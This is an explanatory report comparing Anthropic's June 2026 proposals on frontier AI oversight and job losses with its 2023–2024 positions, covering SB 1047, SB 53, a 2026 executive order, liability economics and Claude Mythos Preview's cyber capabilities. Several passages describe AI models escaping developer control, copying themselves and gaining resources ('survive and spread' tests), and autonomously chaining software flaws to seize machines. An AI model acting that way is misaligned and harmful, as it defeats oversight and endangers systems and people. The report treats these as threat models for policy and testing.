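# Anthropic's June 2026 policy frameworks compared with its earlier positions

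## What Anthropic published in June 2026, and the background

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence (AI) company based in San Francisco. It develops and sells the Claude models, which write text and code and can carry out long tasks on their own. On 10 June 2026 the company published two policy proposals, one on government oversight of the most capable AI models and one on workers who lose their jobs to AI, together with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

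Anthropic had been advising governments on AI since 2023, and its advice had changed. In 2025 it mainly asked them to require large developers to disclose how they test their models and manage the risks. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which announced the new proposals, said that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Anthropic has a commercial stake in the proposed rules, since they would bind both it and its main competitors.

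### The three documents

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) is the proposal on oversight. It recommends how governments should address the most serious risks from AI in the near term, first through duties on developers and then through public preparedness for biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic wrote it mainly for the US federal government. Amodei called it a legislative proposal, but it contains recommendations, not bill text. Anthropic offered several options for how a government could block a dangerous release, which is the most contested matter, but did not choose among them.

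The Economic Policy Framework concerns job losses in the United States. Anthropic (2026) described it as an initial framework and arranged it in three tiers by the unemployment rate, so that governments would have responses ready before they knew how bad the disruption would be. It is further from legislation than the first proposal. Anthropic called it "necessarily incomplete" in its summary of the economic half of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Gizmodo joked in the headline of *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* that the company had "a concept of a plan". Anthropic also pledged money for research and fellowships.

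Amodei's essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the reasoning behind both. He argued that AI improves much faster than legislatures act, and that by 2026 the evidence of danger had become strong enough to justify binding rules. He also wrote about drug approval, civil liberties and competition with authoritarian states, on which Anthropic published no framework that day. He published the essay on his own website under his own name, but used it to present the company's proposals.

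### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. A program that only reads X-rays is not a frontier model, however well it performs, because it is not general-purpose.

Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws use training FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of size. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the 10²⁵ in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework. A data center sustaining 10¹⁹ operations a second would reach 10²⁵ in under twelve days and 10²⁶ in almost four months. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not California's.

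Anthropic recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53, which covers foreseeable risks that a model materially contributes to mass death, injury or very large damage. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A model that helped someone make and release a deadly virus would qualify, unless it had only repeated information publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, which the law excludes.

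A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing such risks. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. The company adopted the first version in September 2023 and has rewritten it often. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version on 10 June 2026 was 3.3, which was two weeks old.

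A system card is a public document that reports how a developer tested a particular model and what it found, whereas a safety framework covers the developer's general practice. The system card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and it was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling to the general public.

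Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. If Congress passed a weak disclosure law for AI developers and barred states from having their own, California could no longer enforce SB 53. This was a real possibility in 2026. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

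The last distinction is between enforcement before harm and liability after it. If a developer skips a safety test that the law requires and releases the model anyway, enforcement before harm lets the government fine the developer or seek an order against it even if nothing bad has happened. If the law provides only for liability after harm, the developer faces no penalty until the model has done damage and someone sues over it. Anthropic called the first kind "pre-harm enforcement" in its 2024 letters. SB 53 already has a limited form of it. Developers that break its disclosure rules face civil penalties whether or not anyone has come to harm, but the state has no power under the law to stop a release.

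### The law in June 2026

Of the three state laws Anthropic had supported, only SB 53 was in force when the company published its proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results and to report serious incidents.

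New York had adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's announcement was therefore slightly premature in describing safety frameworks and system cards as "already required by California and New York law".

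Illinois had not yet enacted its bill, SB 315, which would add annual outside audits to the disclosure duties. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reported that the state's House of Representatives had approved it unanimously on 27 May and that Governor JB Pritzker was set to sign it. Amodei's essay already listed it among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. The legislature sent the bill to the governor on 26 June, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported his signature on 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a safety framework start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm's lawyers think the three laws are similar enough to work as a national standard in practice, because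 developers of frontier models operate nationwide.

Congress had passed nothing comparable. What the federal government had was an executive order, eight days old when Anthropic published. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and most of it concerns the defense of government computer systems. Section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review that would work as follows:

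1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
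4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days thus end with a limited release to selected partners, which may come well before a public release. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

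Every part of this is voluntary for developers. A clause at the end of the section provides that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer could decline the review, or release a model that the review found dangerous, without breaking the order. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so dangerous knowledge of biological viruses would not be grounds for covering a model. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and wrote that Anthropic's proposal went further.

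### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview as its main reason for asking for more. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it to the public. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and its skill at finding security flaws came from its general ability to program and reason. That was part of what worried Anthropic, because other developers could expect the same result as their own models improved.

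In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the makers had already repaired:

- A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker could crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.
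- A flaw in FFmpeg, a program that a great deal of other software uses to handle video, was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model found several flaws and combined them without human help. Together they let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

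Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to get such flaws fixed before attackers had similar models. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. In a 22 May update, also part of *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software.

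The update is more informative about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Mythos Preview estimated that more than 1,000 projects contained 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (about 91%) were real flaws and 1,094 (about 62%) deserved the high or critical rating.

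By 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 projects, but only 97 of them, about 6%, had been patched. These figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a mailing list on open-source security. Two days before the June documents appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust.

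Anthropic had explained in the May update why it was withholding details. The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, so that users have time to update, and most of that period had yet to pass. Some of the volunteers who maintain open-source projects had also asked the company to report more slowly because they could not keep up. These are good reasons, but withholding the details left outsiders unable to check most of the total. Schneier's complaint therefore has some force against the headline numbers, but less against the claim that the model was unusually capable, for which there was other evidence. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser after testing it with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

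The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The researchers also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The researchers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

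All of this evidence concerns cyberattacks. The Advanced AI Framework also covers biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research. Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's case on these risks only indirectly, as a sign of how fast a dangerous ability can arrive. Amodei wrote that he believed biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy might come soon after.

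### The earlier statements

Anthropic's main earlier statements to governments on these subjects were:

- June 2023: comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US federal agency, on how to hold AI developers accountable.
- July 2023: Amodei's testimony on AI risk to a subcommittee of the US Senate.
- March 2024: an essay in favor of third-party testing of AI models.
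- July and August 2024: two letters on SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom later vetoed.
- October 2024: an essay in favor of narrowly targeted regulation.
- July 2025: the 2025 transparency framework, a proposal that the law should make the largest developers disclose their safety practices.
- September 2025: an endorsement of SB 53, before Newsom signed it.
- October 2025: a list of economic policy ideas that, in the words of Anthropic, "merit further study".

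## The position of 2023 and early 2024: models should pass tests before release

In 2023 Anthropic wanted the law to require powerful new models to pass safety tests before release. Amodei told the US Senate that such a rule might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

The company had begun with a smaller request. In September 2022, co-founder Jack Clark asked a Senate committee to support better testing of AI through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) compared such testing to the safety standards that give people confidence in cars, food and drugs, but he did not ask for it to be compulsory.

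In April 2023 Anthropic asked Congress to give NIST's AI programs $15 million and 22 staff positions on top of what they had that year, enough to double their staff. Under the proposal, set out in Anthropic's memo *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), NIST could then run a voluntary testbed where developers would check their models before release. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), the accompanying post, called measurement a prerequisite for effective regulation, since "it's hard to manage what you can't measure". Two months later Anthropic was also asking for compulsory tests.

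### The argument from extrapolation

In his testimony of 25 July 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) argued for acting early, starting with the pace of AI progress. He measured the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Together, these estimates imply that the power of AI systems was growing about 6 to 20 times a year, or 30 to 400 times over two years.

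That is a wide range, and it measures what goes into a model, which matters only if abilities grow too. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the evidence for this link at a Senate forum that December. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) explained that several of Anthropic's founders had worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which show that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. But these laws describe general ability and do not predict when a model will be able to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic had also written in April that some capabilities and risks "can emerge abruptly".

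Amodei based his warning about biological weapons on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. It examined the steps in making a weapon that require specialist knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from that, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. Many more people could then attempt a large-scale attack. He described the results only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. Secrecy is sensible with such a subject, but it meant the public could not check the part of his argument that most needed evidence.

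The case for legislation was that if dangerous models were two to three years away, Congress had to write rules for those models rather than for the chatbots already available, and that voluntary promises would not be enough. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had made such promises at the White House the week before, but Amodei warned that not every developer would behave responsibly, and that bad actors could steal a model or adapt a freely available one.

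The rules also have to apply before release, because afterwards it may be too late. Amodei explained why at the hearing transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). A developer that runs a model on its own servers can alter it or cut off a user who misuses it. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't alter those copies or cut off the people using them.

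Amodei told the senators to aim for 2025 or 2026. The timing of this forecast was fairly accurate, since Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, a little under three years after he testified. The forecast was less accurate about which danger would come first, since he had been most worried about biology and the clearest evidence came from cyberattacks.

### Tests, auditors and a registry

Amodei compared the AI models of the near future to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if designed or used badly. He repeated the comparison in June 2026, in the essay that accompanied Anthropic's two frameworks, but there he described transparency as the company's answer to the uncertainty of 2023 and 2024.

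In 2023 he wanted new models to pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release. Testers would examine a model at regular checkpoints in its training to find dangerous abilities before training went much further. They would give priority to biological, cyber and radiological misuse. The tests could also measure whether a model could escape human control, and could cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright. At the hearing he described the aim as "basically prior restraint", using a legal term for stopping something in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

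Amodei acknowledged that strict standards could hold up many releases, because even developers that gave priority to safety had trouble controlling their models. He hoped companies would respond by racing to be the first able to release a powerful model safely. To keep a slower American industry from losing its lead to China, he proposed combining the tests with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and with better security against theft. He said this would give the United States "enough breathing room" to be strict with its own companies.

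Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, which the company sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in June 2023, gives more detail on how a testing system might work. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to submit it to external red teaming, in which outsiders deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. NIST could organize this centrally, or developers could give independent researchers access. *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a short post announcing the comment, includes these recommendations among Anthropic's core policy proposals.

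Developers would also have to register large training runs with their national government before starting them. Anthropic suggested 10²⁶ training FLOP as a plausible cutoff, the figure that California later used in SB 53. A developer might have to report the model's size and type, the expected completion date, the safety plan and the procedure for halting the run, and the government would keep this information confidential. Anthropic regarded the cutoff as a stopgap, because a rule based on computing power alone would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It wanted rules to depend on what a model could do, such as whether it could upload itself to the internet and earn money.

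The comment also contains an early form of blocking power. Once research had established a risk threshold, the law could require developers to test every model against it. A model below the threshold could be deployed after a check that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, deployment would stop, regulators would review the model, and it could be deployed only with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic did not specify who would set the threshold or order the halt.

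Anthropic was more particular about auditors. It had been working since November 2022 with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether its models could "survive and spread", meaning copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. The auditors turned out to depend heavily on Anthropic's staff, who knew best how to draw out a model's abilities.

Deciding how much access to give auditors was also difficult. A model that fails at a task can often do it after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of that task, so an auditor with only an ordinary customer's access would underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. But giving auditors full copies of the model would create more places to steal it from. Anthropic recommended auditors with expertise in both machine learning and security, who would usually fine-tune models through an interface that didn't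 give them the weights. It also suggested that auditors and developers lend each other staff, while acknowledging that this would create conflicts of interest.

Amodei suggested NIST as the agency in charge, a modest choice because NIST develops standards and cannot keep a product off the market. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, wanted a new agency to license companies doing high-risk AI development. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified beside Amodei, supported both licensing and a single agency. Amodei said he was "very agnostic" between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones, as long as the government acted fast.

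Russell doubted that any agency could match the industry's resources. By the figures he had seen, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into startups working toward human-level AI. At that rate, those startups received about as much in an hour as the $15 million Anthropic had requested for NIST.

### The tests did not exist yet

The tests themselves were the weakest part of the proposal, as Amodei acknowledged in his testimony. He wrote that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and much less developed than it was for cars and airplanes. It was hard to find everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it widely, but the tests were supposed to catch those problems before release.

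Anthropic's June comment had given examples of the limits of testing. Eight researchers had spent about two and a half person-years building one set of multiple-choice questions about social bias, even though people do not normally give chatbots multiple-choice exams. If red teamers failed to get dangerous information out of a model, that did not prove the model lacked it. Many people outside the AI companies assumed that precise tests already existed for whatever worried them, and Anthropic said that this was untrue.

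At the hearing Amodei warned that without good measurement, the whole regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp". He expected a dangerous model to pass its tests at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, so he also supported a way to recall models after release. A recall can help with a model on its developer's servers but, he said, not with one whose weights are public. He compared the state of knowledge about AI to the first years after the invention of flight, when people could not tell which of the new machines would crash. This somewhat weakens his other comparison, with modern airliners, because regulators can hold those to demanding standards only after engineers have learned from decades of accidents, and nobody had comparable experience with AI.

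One response would be to make testing compulsory quickly and rely on the resulting pressure to produce better tests, as Amodei hoped strict standards would. The other would be to develop the tests first, and Anthropic leaned this way in parts of its June comment. It wanted good external red teaming to be available before the law made it a condition of release, because almost everyone with the necessary skills worked for an AI company. It also advised policymakers against fixed standards, at least in the near term.

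The choice depends largely on how much time there is. If dangerous models were coming in 2025 or 2026, a government that waited for mature tests might have no binding ones when the models arrived, which is roughly what happened in the United States.

### The more cautious version of March 2024

By early 2024 Anthropic had moved further toward developing the tests first. When the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was three months old, Kaplan had presented it as a "prototype and test case" for regulation. Companies would try out safety rules on themselves, and legislators could learn from the results.

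Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) follows the same plan. The company still considered self-regulation insufficient because it relied on the decisions of individual private firms, and noted that food, medicine, cars and aircraft all have to meet safety standards. It expected that some form of third-party testing would "ultimately" be a legal requirement for releasing a model widely. But it said "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", and proposed several years of trials to find out. In July 2023, Amodei had wanted a system in place by 2025 or 2026.

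The requirement would apply only to the largest models, those trained with the most computing power. Testing would have two stages:

1. The developer runs a fast, automated test that covers many risks. It is deliberately oversensitive, since a false alarm costs less than a missed danger.
2. If that test finds a possible problem, human experts examine the model more thoroughly.

Several kinds of organization would share the work. Private firms could test models under contract to developers or carry out legally required tests, much as accounting firms audit company books. Universities could run their own programs, some under government supervision. Government agencies would fund and check the system but conduct only a few tests directly, mainly on threats to national security, where some of the necessary knowledge is classified.

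Anthropic also described what it would do if a model proved able to speed up the making of biological weapons or carry out complex cyberattacks. It might remove the ability from the public version or restrict it to customers whose identity it had checked, and it would make sure the relevant agencies knew. It did not propose letting a government stop the release. The federal testing that followed was also voluntary, under an agreement Anthropic signed with NIST in August 2024, according to congressional testimony by Clark (2025).

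Anthropic argued for caution because regulation burdens both the agency that enforces it and the firms that comply, and is hard to remove once passed. It therefore favored what it called the "minimal viable policy". It thought tests that were easy to run but did not measure safety would achieve nothing, while accurate but expensive ones would favor rich companies over small ones. It also saw a danger in moving too slowly, because a major accident could provoke hasty rules that were both stifling and ineffective.

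Anthropic also discussed regulatory capture, in which a powerful company bends the rules to its own advantage, using a well-funded AI company as its example. It conceded that it was "not an impartial actor" on whether developers should be free to publish their models' weights, since it mostly sold access to models whose weights it kept private. To guard against capture, it proposed building up testing capacity outside the large companies. This would help, but developers would pay some of the proposed testers as contractors, and Anthropic had found in 2023 that outside auditors relied heavily on a developer's staff.

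In March 2024 Anthropic expressed only a general concern about burdensome rules. By July it was applying that concern to a particular California bill and arguing against enforcement before harm had occurred.

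## The position of mid-2024: California's SB 1047 and liability after harm

By July 2024, a year after Amodei's Senate testimony, Anthropic wanted the law to punish AI developers mainly for catastrophes they had helped cause. The company set out this new position in two letters about SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced in February.

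### What SB 1047 would have required

Legislators amended the bill several times. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes a version close to the one Anthropic objected to. That version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. No such model existed yet, and the most advanced ones had used about a tenth of that computing power.

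The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed serious crimes on its own. A developer would have had duties at each stage of a model's life:

1. Before training, it would have to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and adopt a written safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The framework had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to identify tests that could show this.
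2. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. From 2028 it would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
3. After release, it would have to certify its compliance every year and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors, review the certifications and, from 2027, adjust the computing threshold. California's attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and 30% for later violations, so a developer that had spent $100 million could owe $10 million the first time and $30 million the next. A court could also order a developer to shut down or delete a model, but only after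 harm or in the face of an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic objected mainly to the fines, which could be imposed without either.

### The letter of 23 July 2024

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if the legislature changed it substantially. The company agreed that catastrophic risks were serious and that private firms had too little incentive to manage them. It had applied its own safety framework to two major product launches and considered the work a reasonable burden for any company that could afford a $100 million model. It wanted all frontier developers to have such a framework and to be honest with the public about it.

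Anthropic objected to letting the state decide what a good framework contained. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the company's own, and the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Nobody had written such a framework before Anthropic, and Anthropic's was less than a year old. The company argued that if the people who build the models could not get the rules right at the first attempt, officials probably would not either, and that a legal standard would be harder to correct than a company policy. It said the state might require costly measures that did nothing for safety.

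Anthropic opposed the Frontier Model Division for similar reasons. It argued that the office would have a broad but vague mandate to set standards in a field without established practices, that its staff would have no experience developing frontier models, and that its decisions could depend on its political agenda. Anthropic also reasoned that California would not need the office if there were no detailed standards to enforce.

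Anthropic's alternative, which it called deterrence, would require each large developer to write and publish a safety framework but let the developer decide its contents. The state could act before harm occurred if a developer had no framework, did not follow the one it had, or made materially false statements about it. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the framework when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose defective framework had materially contributed to the catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

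Suppose a developer promises to test whether its model can help make biological weapons. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could penalize the developer for skipping the test or lying about the result, but not for promising only a weak test and carrying it out. If a terrorist later used the model to kill many people, though, the weak test would count against the developer in court.

This would have been a significant extension of liability, and Anthropic explained why AI developers should accept it when other manufacturers do not. A laptop maker is not responsible for an attack planned on one of its machines, because it has no realistic way to prevent the attack, but an AI developer can in principle train its model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse of their models and take reasonable measures against it.

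Anthropic also kept one exception that let the state act before any harm occurred, even if a company had broken no promise. It covered "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", but Anthropic did not define "imminent" or explain how officials would learn of such a risk.

### Which changes Anthropic obtained

Wiener told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that he was not interested in "a symbolic bill" and would reject amendments that made the bill weak. But on 15 August he accepted many of the changes Anthropic wanted. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the text both houses passed at the end of the month.

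| Subject | The bill in July | Anthropic's request | The final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Included contractors and subcontractors | Developers' direct employees only | Still included contractors and subcontractors |
| Model weights | A court could order deletion | Keep a few copies under high security | No mention of deletion, but a court could order any relief it found appropriate |
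| Fines on developers for safety violations before harm | Broadly available | Only for a missing or ignored framework, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Frontier Model Division | Included | Removed | Removed, with its main duties moved to an existing agency |

Anthropic gave practical reasons for the first three requests. It said that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people handling an incident. It thought the rules on contractors could reach anyone "from data labelers to food vendors", and that loosely worded protections would encourage spurious complaints that leaked trade secrets. It also argued that deleting a model would destroy something that took enormous time and money to create, whereas a few well-guarded copies could preserve it. In June 2026 Anthropic again recommended 15 days for incident reports,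 but it now wanted contractors to have whistleblower protection.

Anthropic also objected to a requirement that developers describe all tests precisely before training began, since training can take months and developers learn during it which tests they need. Wiener changed the bill to require the descriptions before release instead. He also removed a rule requiring uniform prices for access to models and computing power, which Anthropic considered irrelevant to catastrophes.

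The amendments limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Its July proposal would have let the state penalize a developer for failing to publish a safety framework or for ignoring its own. Under the final bill, the attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to comply, but could fine it for such a violation only if there was harm or an imminent risk.

### The letter of 21 August 2024

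Amodei signed the second letter, to Governor Newsom. In it, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a supporter of the bill, later said that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support". That is stronger than what Amodei wrote, since he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. The post also reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill while xAI supported it, so even qualified approval set Anthropic apart from most of its largest competitors.

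Two of Anthropic's remaining worries were about enforcement before any harm had occurred. The final bill required annual outside audits from 2026, and a state agency would write binding rules for the auditors. Developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations, but the auditors would judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic feared that this could indirectly bring back detailed state standards.

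Anthropic's other worry was about injunctions, or court orders. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could seek an injunction against any violation. The state could therefore have asked a court to stop a release before anyone was hurt. Anthropic called this "a vector for overreach", although it thought the power was much narrower than before. According to Calvin, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If so, the remaining power overlapped considerably with the exception for imminent catastrophes that Anthropic had proposed in July. In June 2026 the company included lawsuits of this kind among its options for stopping unsafe models.

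Amodei also described a dilemma that he thought explained much of the disagreement among experts. Fast progress made regulation urgent, because serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. But it also meant that methods of reducing the risk were still changing, so detailed rules would soon be out of date. He favored adaptable regulation, such as requiring a safety process without prescribing its contents. He thought "prescriptive" rules, like those for aircraft and cars, could make more sense once the industry had established good practices, perhaps in as little as two to three years. Twenty-two months later, Anthropic proposed giving the government power to block releases.

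In the letter, Amodei also argued against relying only on disclosure, which Anthropic made its main request the following year. If the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He wanted "harder incentives" as well, and suggested stronger liability, private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes, or rules on insurance. He preferred in principle that Congress act, but doubted that it would do so in time.

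### Whether liability would have been enough

Anthropic's argument has a respectable basis in economics. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared the two approaches mathematically. In his model, a company spends an amount x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of precaution for society is the one that minimizes the total expected cost:

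x + p(x)h

A regulator who cannot tell how much harm each company might do has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. A company that knows how much harm it might do can set a better standard for itself, and liability gives it a reason to. Anthropic made essentially this point when it wrote that developers were better placed than most others to find out which precautions worked.

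The difficulty is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If its assets are y, and the probability that it faces a lawsuit after an accident is q, the company will instead minimize:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

If a developer with $10 billion in assets caused a catastrophe that cost $200 billion, it could pay at most $10 billion in damages. A safeguard that reduces the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $2 billion to society but saves the developer only $100 million in expected damages, even if a lawsuit is certain. A developer that cared only about money would not spend $500 million on the safeguard, although society would gain four times that amount.

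Shavell found that regulation works better than liability when companies can pay for only a small part of the harm or are unlikely to face a lawsuit. When these problems are less severe, it is best to use both, with a lower regulatory standard than would be needed without liability. This supports a version of SB 1047 with modest requirements, but it fits poorly with a proposal that let each developer choose its own requirements. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) adds administrative costs to the comparison, which favors Anthropic's side, but concludes that activities with major hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

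The model leaves out some things that would help Anthropic's case. People who run AI companies may care about their reputations or about avoiding deaths. The regulator in the model also knows how harm is distributed across companies, whereas nobody in 2024 had good estimates for AI. A regulator with poor information could set a standard that was useless as well as expensive. But companies can be mistaken too, and Shavell showed that liability works less well when they underestimate the danger. Anthropic had recommended its plan partly because skeptics could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

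Critics raised the problem of unpayable damages in online discussions of the July letter. They pointed out that governments penalize nuclear plants for unsafe practices without waiting for an accident, and argued that AI developers should likewise pay for creating a risk. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil had addressed the problem in May, when he discussed an earlier version of the bill in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024). He favored more liability than Anthropic did, and wanted developers to pay for harm from their models' inherent dangers even if nobody could prove carelessness. Otherwise a developer could escape liability by showing that nobody had yet thought of a better precaution. Anthropic's proposal had the same weakness, because it compared a developer's framework with existing standards and best practices, in an industry that by its own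 account had hardly any.

For disasters too large for any company to pay for, Weil suggested two additions:

- **Punitive damages.** Courts could impose these after smaller accidents, and base the amount on the much larger disaster that might have happened.
- **Compulsory insurance.** An insurer would have to judge the risk before a developer could release a potentially dangerous model, although no insurer could cover the very worst outcomes.

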